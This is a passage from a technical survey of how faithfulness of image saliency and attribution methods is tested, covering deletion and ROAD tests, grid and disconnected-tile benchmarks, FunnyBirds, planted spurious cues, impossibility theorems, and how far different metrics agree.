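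The comparison on ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours, covers only a transformer. The strongest method there that didn't optimise the curves was TIS, which rates patches by removing groups of them. AHA scored 0.716 on insertion minus deletion and TIS scored 0.565. On ROAD, the scores were 0.555 and 0.543. The two scales differ, but AHA's wide lead on the measure it was trained on became very narrow on ROAD, which it wasn't trained on. MDA, which optimises the curves separately for every photograph, scored 0.624 on insertion minus deletion but only 0.498 on ROAD, below TIS.

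Jiao and colleagues also checked LIMA's rankings by using them to train the classifier. Their method penalises a network when the search picks different regions in a photograph and its flipped or rotated copy. Accuracy on such altered photographs rose by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by up to 0.30 points. Training on the rankings would be unlikely to help if they had nothing to do with how the networks work, but gains this small are only weak evidence that the rankings are accurate.

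## Networks and images built so that the right answer is known

Arguments about deletion curves and randomised weights are hard to settle because nobody knows what a correct saliency map for an ordinary network looks like. Some researchers therefore build cases where they do know. For example, if they cut every connection between one part of an image and the class score, any highlighting of that part is an error.

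### Four photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game, a test from 2021, combines photographs of different classes into a grid and scores a saliency map made for one of those classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that fall in that class's tile. In a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), object that the network still processes the whole picture, so any tile can add to the score. In one of their grids, a dog in the lower right affected the score for a different breed in the upper left, so a map that marked both dogs may have been correct.

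Their own variant, DiFull, removes this ambiguity by running the convolutional layers on each tile separately and giving each tile its own classifier, so the other three tiles can't affect the score. It uses no filler, because the weights that would let those tiles affect the score are zero. The upper left and lower right tiles show the same class, which exposes maps that mark anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

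Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each test on VGG11 and ResNet18, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence:

| Method, at its usual layer | Ordinary grid | Disconnected tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Little better than an even spread | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse, because it marks both tiles of the class |
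| RISE | Poor | Poor, with about half the maps well placed |

The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero, and any method that propagates gradients backwards therefore leaves that pixel blank. Even guided backpropagation passes the test, although its maps barely differ between classes.

Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients across cells. Suppose each tile has one cell, and a feature map has the value 4 on both dogs and 0 elsewhere. The classifier for the upper left tile has a gradient of 1 in that tile's cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.25 and gives both dogs a value of 1, so only half of the heatmap's total is in the correct tile. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps each cell's own gradient, gives the dog in the upper left tile a value of 4 and the other dog 0.

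This failure depends on the network's architecture and doesn't arise at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, where all cells of a feature map have the same gradient. It is a greater concern for networks that have learned to rely on one fixed region of the image.

RISE scores low partly because it gives a pixel with no influence the average score over all masks rather than zero. If that average is 0.4 and the pixels in the right tile get 0.6, the tile's share is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 · 0.4), or 0.33, even though the map ranks every pixel correctly. Rao and colleagues also used only 1,000 masks, far fewer than in *RISE*, which probably made the maps noisier.

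### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network above the last feature maps, whereas gradient methods usually trace the output back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to the last feature maps, both located the right tile about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did very badly when they applied it near the input. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid therefore comes from having an easier task.

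The pixel maps also contained more information than their scores suggested. When maps of 448 × 448 pixel pictures were blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. The values of single pixels were noisy, but their sums over large areas pointed to the right tile. Blurring helped gradient × input on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. It also failed on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the numbers between layers, so Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to batch normalisation.

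Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends on seven CNNs and also tested LRP. LRP did well on the ordinary grid at every layer when its rules favoured positive contributions, but poorly at the pixels when they treated positive and negative contributions equally. Rao and colleagues explain that the successful rules mostly carry the last layer's pattern down to the pixels and neglect the negative evidence in the layers between. They also show that one can rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that LRP marks pixels that have no influence.

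They describe DiFull as a necessary but not sufficient test. It detects attribution in the wrong tile, but it doesn't show whether a map highlights, for example, a dog's ear or the lawn within the right tile.

### Cells with a built-in answer

A designer can judge a map within a single object by drawing the object and recording which features define its class. Tjoa and Guan, in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), generate pictures of cells in ten classes. Three are round cells that are plain or contain a bar or a plus sign, three are rectangles with borders of different colours, three are round cells with one, three or eight tails, and the tenth has no cell. Each picture comes with a correct map that assigns 0.9 to the distinguishing features, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background.

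They compared nine methods on ResNet34, AlexNet and VGG by precision (the share of marked pixels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct pixels that are marked). They conclude that heat maps do not necessarily match what people would intuitively call an explanation.

That does not establish that the maps are unfaithful, because Tjoa and Guan know how they drew the cells but not how the networks tell them apart. The correct map for a plain round cell gives the border 0.9 and the inside 0.4. But only the empty inside distinguishes this cell from one with a bar, just as the blank gap in a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. If a network relies on the inside, a faithful map would lose points for highlighting it.

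### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* reduces this problem by checking what the network does when a part is missing. The dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each species combines one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which allows 2,592 combinations. The software can render the same bird without its beak, so there is no hole in the image to fill. To make the network familiar with incomplete birds, half of the training images can have missing parts, and every species that fits the remaining parts then counts as a correct answer.

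Three scores matter most here. Completeness checks whether the marked parts are enough for the prediction and whether the map leaves out irrelevant ones. The order of parts is the rank correlation between the values in the map and the drop in the logit when each part is removed. Class sensitivity checks whether maps for two other species mark the parts that each shares with the bird, with 0.5 as chance. *FunnyBirds* rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1 before averaging the three, but the table shows it on the usual scale from −1 to 1:

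| Explanation | Completeness | Order of parts | Class sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| RISE, VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
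| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | −0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

A B-cos network is a CNN whose design pushes its weights to align with its inputs, so that the weights can serve as an explanation. Built-in explanations come both first and last in the table, so they do not guarantee a good score. LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is not comparable with the others, because the benchmark treats its maps as yes-or-no markings and gives it zero for two of the three parts of the score. On completeness alone, LIME and integrated gradients both scored 0.86 on ResNet-50.

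ProtoPNet's boxes were often in the wrong place. Of 1,000 matched patches, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, 18.5% contained four or five parts, and only 51% touched the same part as the prototype they were matched to. But random misplacement would give a correlation near zero, so the correlation of −0.52 suggests a more systematic error, possibly in how the benchmark converts boxes into values for parts.

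The modest correlations for the other methods may partly reflect the dataset. It has only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird's species. If the tail is missing, the chance that another species matches the remaining parts is about 14%, and the chance is lower for any other missing part. A well-trained network's score therefore need not fall much when one part is removed. If several drops are small, their order may depend on chance effects of training that no map could be expected to capture.

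### One missing patch out of sixteen

The same group later applied the idea to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024). They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune existing networks with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The test then blanks out each patch in turn and measures the rank correlation between the drops in the logit and the map's totals for the patches. Because the patches blanked out in training are random, as in F-Fidelity, the same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every method.

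The extra training changed ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the probability it gave the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. BagNet's accuracy rose more, from 64.2% to 68.4%.

| Explanation (ResNet-50 for the post-hoc methods) | Correlation before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | not given | 0.797 |
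| B-cos network | not given | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of random pixels | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradients | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient × input | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM's lead disappears once the network has been trained with missing patches. Its score of 0.236 is close to the 0.254 that Selvaraju and colleagues measured against occlusion, so unfamiliar masks are not the main reason their figure was low. Signs also mattered, since taking absolute values cut the best integrated gradients result from 0.255 to 0.125.

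BagNet's large lead is real, but the test suits a network that adds up scores from small windows. Windows that straddle two patches probably account for much of the gap between 0.797 and 1. Occlusion, which Hesse and colleagues didn't include, would score exactly 1 if it used the same patches, because the test's reference answer is an occlusion map. The benchmark therefore measures how well methods that need less computation predict the effect of removing one patch. Its reference answer, like any occlusion map, misses redundant evidence.

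The benchmark can compare networks as well as methods. Most maps became less accurate as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and more accurate when the networks had no batch normalisation. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered almost every score.

### Planted cues, and whether people find them

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, they classified the network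 as relying on it. They used networks with a rate below 10% for every cue as controls.

The researchers then compared maps of the two kinds of network made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On images that contained the tag or stripes, someone who already suspected the cue could find it in the maps. The maps were less effective for blur, which has no clear outline. They also marked the cue for control networks that didn't rely on it.

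When the image contained no cue, the maps could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network. This seriously limits their usefulness but does not necessarily mean they are unfaithful. A map can mark only what is in the picture, so even a faithful map of an X-ray without a tag cannot show whether the network relies on tags. The false alarms are better evidence of unfaithfulness, although a cue that changes few labels may still change the score slightly.

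Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw only the predictions, while others received SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. No explanation helped participants who had not been warned about possible cues. Only TCAV helped those who had been warned, and only when the cues were visible.

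*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation. It is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc methods may reveal cues nobody suspected. Even if the maps contain this information, a user has to notice it.

### What a complete attribution can't reveal

Built cases can show that a method fails on some networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general limit for a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The question is how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its present value. The theorem has four conditions:

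- The method is complete, as integrated gradients are.
- It is linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours satisfies

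specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the rates of correct answers for each behaviour, in the worst case over all networks that fit it. Tossing a coin achieves 1.

Three functions of a single feature show why. The feature's present value is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0):

| Function | Slope near x = 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
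| A: x | 1 | 1 |
| B: 1.5x up to x = 0.8, then 2 − x | −1 | 1 |
| C: 0.8 up to x = 0.8, then x | 1 | 0.2 |

A and B have the same attribution, but raising x increases one and lowers the other. A and C behave identically near 1 but have different attributions. This is possible because the attribution depends on the network's output at the baseline, which is far from 1, and a flexible network can behave in any way between the two points. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a pixel must have the same attribution in a network that uses only that pixel as in a network with no other inputs.

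Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they give the correct answer if the change is small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover setting a feature to the baseline itself. With a single feature, the attribution is exactly the effect of that change. The theorem does cover other fillers, so attributions with a black baseline put no limit on what happens when a pixel turns grey.

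A worst-case result over all possible networks may not be a good guide to trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten CNNs on each of three sets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and at finding the pixels the output was most sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although the theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients. Completeness and linearity therefore can't be the whole reason for the poor results. Single pixels also have tiny effects, so the experiments provide little evidence about patches.

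### Asking the network directly

The theorem limits what someone can infer from an attribution, but a user who can run the network doesn't have to infer anything. To find out whether a pixel matters within a range, one can try n random values in that range and check whether the output changes. Suppose it either stays constant or changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and never changes faster than L per unit. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

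1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.04, 57 runs of the network are enough for a 90% chance. This works because the runs test the network in the range the user is asking about, whereas an attribution also depends on the network's behaviour at the baseline.

Occlusion directly measures the effect of replacing one patch with one filler. Testing combinations takes exponentially more runs as the number of features that vary together grows. In one of the paper's examples, ten pixels required about 20,000 runs. A short list of numbers avoids these runs, but only by leaving out most of the network's behaviour.

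### From built cases to ordinary networks

*FunnyBirds* claims that its findings translate well to real data. This can be checked in its successor, where Hesse and colleagues list scores for 19 post-hoc methods on both the artificial birds and ImageNet. The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of about 0.67, and BagNet comes first on both among networks with built-in explanations. The artificial birds are therefore a fair but imprecise guide to which methods do well on photographs. For example, integrated gradients did best with a baseline of zeros on the birds and with a baseline of random pixels on photographs, and plain gradients ranked 15th on the birds but 8th on photographs.

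Results also vary between networks trained on the same bird images. Grad-CAM's correlation with the effect of removing parts was 0.50 on VGG16 and 0.10 on ResNet-50, a larger gap than between most methods. A good result on an artificial dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a different architecture. A failure carries over only if the new network also has its cause. For Grad-CAM's mistake with disconnected tiles, the cause is a layer whose cells have different gradients.

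Even a completely understood network may not have a single right answer. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the best method under a deletion test can depend on the filler even for a linear model. For example, suppose the score is 2a + b for two pixels with the values a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. Replacing each pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 1.0 for a and 0.8 for b, so a ranks first. Replacing each with a grey of 0.4 lowers it by 0.2 for a and 0.4 for b, so b ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* also compared more than 15 methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that their ranking was highly sensitive to the filler.

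Leaving out the baseline doesn't help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attributions can't add up to the output itself if irrelevant features must get zero. For example, a network that always outputs 5 ignores every pixel, so its attributions are all 0 and can't add up to 5.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on rankings when features carry overlapping information, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Suppose two equally accurate networks recognise cows by the grass, but one relies more on the left strip and the other on the right. If a ranking has to put one strip above the other, no single order is faithful to both networks. A map can still be faithful to one particular network, but it may then change after retraining, even if accuracy stays the same.

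## Whether the tests agree with one another

Researchers can check a faithfulness measure against the truth only in cases built with a known answer. In other cases, they can check whether it gives consistent results and whether it agrees with other measures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed statistical methods from psychology, where researchers have a similar problem when they test traits they can't observe directly.

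### Images as examiners

In psychology, a test is valid if it measures what it should and reliable if its results are consistent. A reliable test can be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms, but a valid test has to be reliable. Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and they calculate three kinds of reliability:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image.
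- Inter-method reliability is high if the methods' scores rise and fall together from one image to the next.
- Internal consistency is high if two measures agree on which of a method's maps are the better ones.

The last two are rank correlations. For inter-rater reliability they use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the orders are random. With two methods and many images, α is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of images on which the first method does better. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. To reach 0.65 in the two-method case, the same method has to do better on about 90% of the images. If it does better on only 60%, α is 0.04.

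Tomsett and colleagues trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 and compared four methods on all 10,000 test images: plain gradients, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that assigns no negative values. They deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded the average drop in the class probability. A third measure was the correlation between each pixel's value in the map and the drop when only that pixel changed. These are the values of α with two fillers:

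| Measure | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 100 pixels, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Deleting 100 pixels, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding an edge detector as a fifth method raised the highest value to 0.48, still well short of 0.65.

When α is low, someone with a single photograph can't tell from the average over 10,000 images which method's map to trust. The average can still be precise. The measure isn't necessarily faulty either, since SHAP may really explain one photograph better and plain gradients another.

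The correlations between measures are harder to excuse. The table shows them for each method's maps, with the average colour as filler except where noted:

| Measures compared | Plain gradients | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and deletion, most important first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Deletion, most and least important first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
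| Deletion, most important first, with random colours and with the average colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.77 in the second row probably means that the two tests disagree. A large drop counts in a map's favor when the most important pixels are removed first, but against it when the least important are removed first. If the correlations use the raw drops, as the definitions suggest, SHAP's maps tended to do well on one test for the same images on which they did badly on the other. A likely reason is that the classifier easily stops predicting the original label for some photographs, whichever pixels are removed, so both tests partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

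### Opposite winners from the two ends of the list

The two deletion orders also ranked the methods differently. With the average colour as filler, gradient × input ranked best when the most important pixels were deleted first, but worst when the least important were deleted first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best on the second test, although the edge detector has no access to the network.

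Tomsett and colleagues trace this to two causes. An edge detector ranks evenly coloured areas such as sky last, and painting them in the average colour has little effect on the network's output. Painting over an edge in that colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so painting over the top-ranked areas affects the output less than it should. Using random colours, which destroy more of the edge, improved the results of the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition on the first test.

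The other cause is that the values are signed. Gradient × input and SHAP rank evidence *against* the class lowest, and removing that evidence should raise the probability of the class. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the probability had almost no room to rise on those images. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than a random order.

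A filler that leaves edges visible is a flaw in the test, but where negative evidence ranks is the tester's decision.

### Consistent across images, inconsistent with each other

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied two of these reliability checks to a variant of the grid pointing game that uses mosaics of four photographs. Two of the tiles show the target class. Positive values in those tiles and negative values in the other two count as correct. Precision is the share of the map's total positive value that lies in the target tiles. Specificity is the share of the total absolute value in the other two tiles that comes from negative values.

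On ResNet50, α for precision was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. On VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. This is more consistent than deletion on CIFAR-10, but Fresz and colleagues found that their measures usually ranked the methods differently. They judged this by eye and did not calculate the agreement. Two maps with made-up totals show how it can happen:

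| | Positive, right tiles | Positive, wrong tiles | Negative, right tiles | Negative, wrong tiles | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Map A resembles the maps of B-cos networks, which had high precision but a specificity near zero because they contained almost no negative values. Map B resembles integrated gradients, whose scores were mostly close to 0.5. The two measures can rank these maps in opposite orders even if each measure gives the same order on every image.

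Reliability doesn't make these measures valid either. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map marking one well-placed pixel would score perfectly.

### Fourteen measures, nine methods and three dummies

The largest of these comparisons is *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, in which Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 measures to nine methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and RISE. They added three dummy methods that contain no information about the network: random numbers, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images on another ResNet-50.

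Stassin and colleagues compared the measures with Kendall's τ and treat two measures as possibly redundant when their τ is above 0.9. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of maps that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so a τ above 0.9 allows at most three reversals.

Only measures of properties other than faithfulness agreed that closely. Two measures of how concentrated a map is had a τ of 0.94 to 1.00, and two measures of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly had a τ of 0.88 to 1.00. Two tests of whether a map responds, one to randomised weights and the other to a switch to a random class, had a τ of 0.53 to 0.76.

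Among the six faithfulness measures, no pair correlated significantly in all three settings. Faithfulness correlation, which works like μFidelity, agreed fairly well with the closely related faithfulness estimate on ImageNet (0.82 and 0.73). On CIFAR-10, pixel flipping, which is the deletion test, agreed with selectivity, which deletes whole patches (0.79). With only 12 maps to rank, a moderate correlation can easily fail a significance test, so these results don't prove that the other measures are unrelated.

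Changing the filler also changed the rankings. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random values on ResNet-50. For pixel flipping, τ between the rankings from two fillers sometimes fell below 0.2. Selectivity was the exception, with every τ above 0.85. The two tests removed similar numbers of pixels per step (196 for selectivity and 224 for pixel flipping), so the main difference was that selectivity removed them as one square. This result is encouraging for tests of patch rankings, but it comes from a single network.

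However, pixel flipping and selectivity both gave the random dummy map a good rank on ResNet-50, so selectivity was stable but wrong. Another measure, which checks whether the probability keeps rising as more important pixels are restored, ranked the dummy map with a bright centre best or worst depending on the dataset. None of the six faithfulness measures consistently ranked all three dummy maps low.

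Stassin and colleagues report average ranks but not how often a dummy beat a real method. A dummy can often beat real methods. In the VGG16 results described earlier, a random order had a better deletion area than eleven of the twelve existing methods that Danese and colleagues tested.

A revised version of the study, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, adds a caution about comparing only a few faithfulness measures.

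### Three winners on one network

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared seven methods in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most measures, but no method came first on all of them.

In their most revealing experiment, several measures were meant to capture the same thing. They pasted objects onto pictures of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should matter to the first classifier and not to the second. They checked this in three ways:

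- The contrast score is the object's average value in the first classifier's map minus its average value in the second's.
- The contrast ratio makes the same comparison with the object's share of each map's total.
- The false alarm rate is how often the scene classifier's map gives an area a higher value with the object there than without it.

| Measure, on ResNet50 | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Contrastive excitation backpropagation |
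|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast score (high is good) | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.492 | 0.268 |
| Contrast ratio (high is good) | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.653 |
| False alarm rate (low is good) | 0.005 | 0.201 | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

A different method comes first on each measure, and Grad-CAM comes first on one and last on another. Li and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM tends to assign high values, which inflates its contrast score. Its 7 × 7 map also extends past the edges of the object, which lowers its ratio.

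### What a measure has to decide

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are to be expected, because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. It says that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but not what the explanation claims. Every measure fills the gap with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, each with its ranking of explanations unchanged. Here are six of them:

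| Measure | Comparison with | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chosen patches alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The image without them | The score falls | One comparison |
| Insertion area | More and more top-ranked patches restored | The score is high | Average |
| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top-ranked patches replaced | The score falls | Average |
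| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of patches replaced | The drop follows the sum of the map's values | Correlation |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered images | The drop equals the map's prediction | Average squared error |

An example from their proof, rescaled here to probabilities, shows how far these choices can matter. An image has four patches and its class has a probability of 1. Masking one patch at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three maps give the patches different values, and the two highest values in each map select the patches for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

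| Values for patches 1 to 4 | Top two | Probability with only these | Probability without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

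Sufficiency favours patches 2 and 3, because they preserve slightly more of the probability on their own. Comprehensiveness reverses the order of the last two maps, because removing patches 3 and 4 leaves almost none of the probability. Infidelity, computed here by masking one patch at a time, favours the occlusion map, which both other measures rank last although all its values are correct.

The example has no noise, and all three measures use the same filler. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in trained networks.

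Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should settle the choices, and their example is letters that tell applicants why a bank refused them a loan. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a letter giving the top two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in the applicant's credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the letter is supposed to help people find such errors, ranking by Shapley values is questionable, even though the values are correct.

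### Poor instruments or different questions

If the measures disagree because they are inaccurate, researchers should improve them and expect them to agree. But the measures may instead test different claims, in which case researchers should not try to make them agree and should choose the one that fits the claim being tested.

Dummy maps provide the best evidence that some tests are poor. A map of random numbers should score badly on a deletion test, whatever claim the test is meant to check. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case with Average Drop, a common measure that multiplies the photograph by the map and records how much confidence the network loses. A map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for two pixels scored about as well as real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, presumably because multiplying a photograph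 by 0.5 only darkens it. The same map scored low on ROAD, which compares the removal of the most and the least important pixels.

Domeniconi and colleagues also placed small geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the label, and checked which measures gave high scores to maps that matched the shapes. Their own measure, ARCC, had the highest correlation with the known answer, and Average Drop had the lowest. ARCC combines ROAD with a reward for small maps and a check that the map stays similar when recomputed on the masked photograph. The reward for small maps probably helped, because the shapes were always small. On the artificial birds of *FunnyBirds*, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

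The effect of the filler also suggests that the tests are poor measures, though less clearly. Someone who wants to know which patches mattered usually doesn't care whether the removed patches are filled with black or white. But even for a linear model, the most important pixel can depend on the filler, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filler is part of the claim being tested or part of the measurement.

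The exact example with four patches supports the other reading, that the tests check different claims, because better measurement couldn't remove the disagreement. The pattern of agreement in the study by Stassin and colleagues also supports it. *DeepFaith* (2025) divides faithfulness measures into those that test a map's values and those that test only their order. The two pairs of measures that agreed best fit this division. Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate use the values, while pixel flipping and selectivity use the order. But different claims can't explain why each pair agreed on some datasets and not on others.

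Each reading therefore seems to explain different disagreements. Much of the conflict between kinds of measure arises because they test different claims. Poor measurement explains why a single kind gives conflicting results when the filler changes, or scores random numbers highly. None of these comparisons included a classifier such as MedicalPatchNet, which could help to separate the two explanations. With a fixed filler, deletion and insertion have the same best patch order for such a classifier, so a conflict between them over which map is best would be harder to attribute to different claims.

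### Reporting a faithfulness score

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) concludes that scores from different papers can't be compared reliably, because fillers, datasets and thresholds vary so much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. That helps only if readers can tell what each number means, so a careful report would state:

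- the claim under test, for example that the marked patches are enough for the label, and why that claim matters for the intended use
- the class, and whether the score is a logit or a probability
- the size of the patches, how many the test removes at each step and where it stops
- the filler, with results for at least one other filler
- the place of negative values in the ranking
- the results for a random map, an edge detector and a bright centre under the same conditions
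- the spread across images as well as the average, including how often one method beat another.

The choice of class needs particular care when a comparison includes maps that don't depend on the class. In their breast scan study, which used a vision transformer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its lead over methods that ignore the class disappeared.

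A result might read as follows, with invented numbers: "Masking the ten top-ranked patches of 16 × 16 pixels with the average colour lowered the 'cow' logit by 2.1, compared with 0.9 for random patches and 1.6 for central ones. The drop was larger than with Grad-CAM's ranking on 62% of the images, and on 55% when we blurred the patches instead." This shows that the method beats the controls and has only a slight advantage over Grad-CAM, which an average area under the curve would not show.
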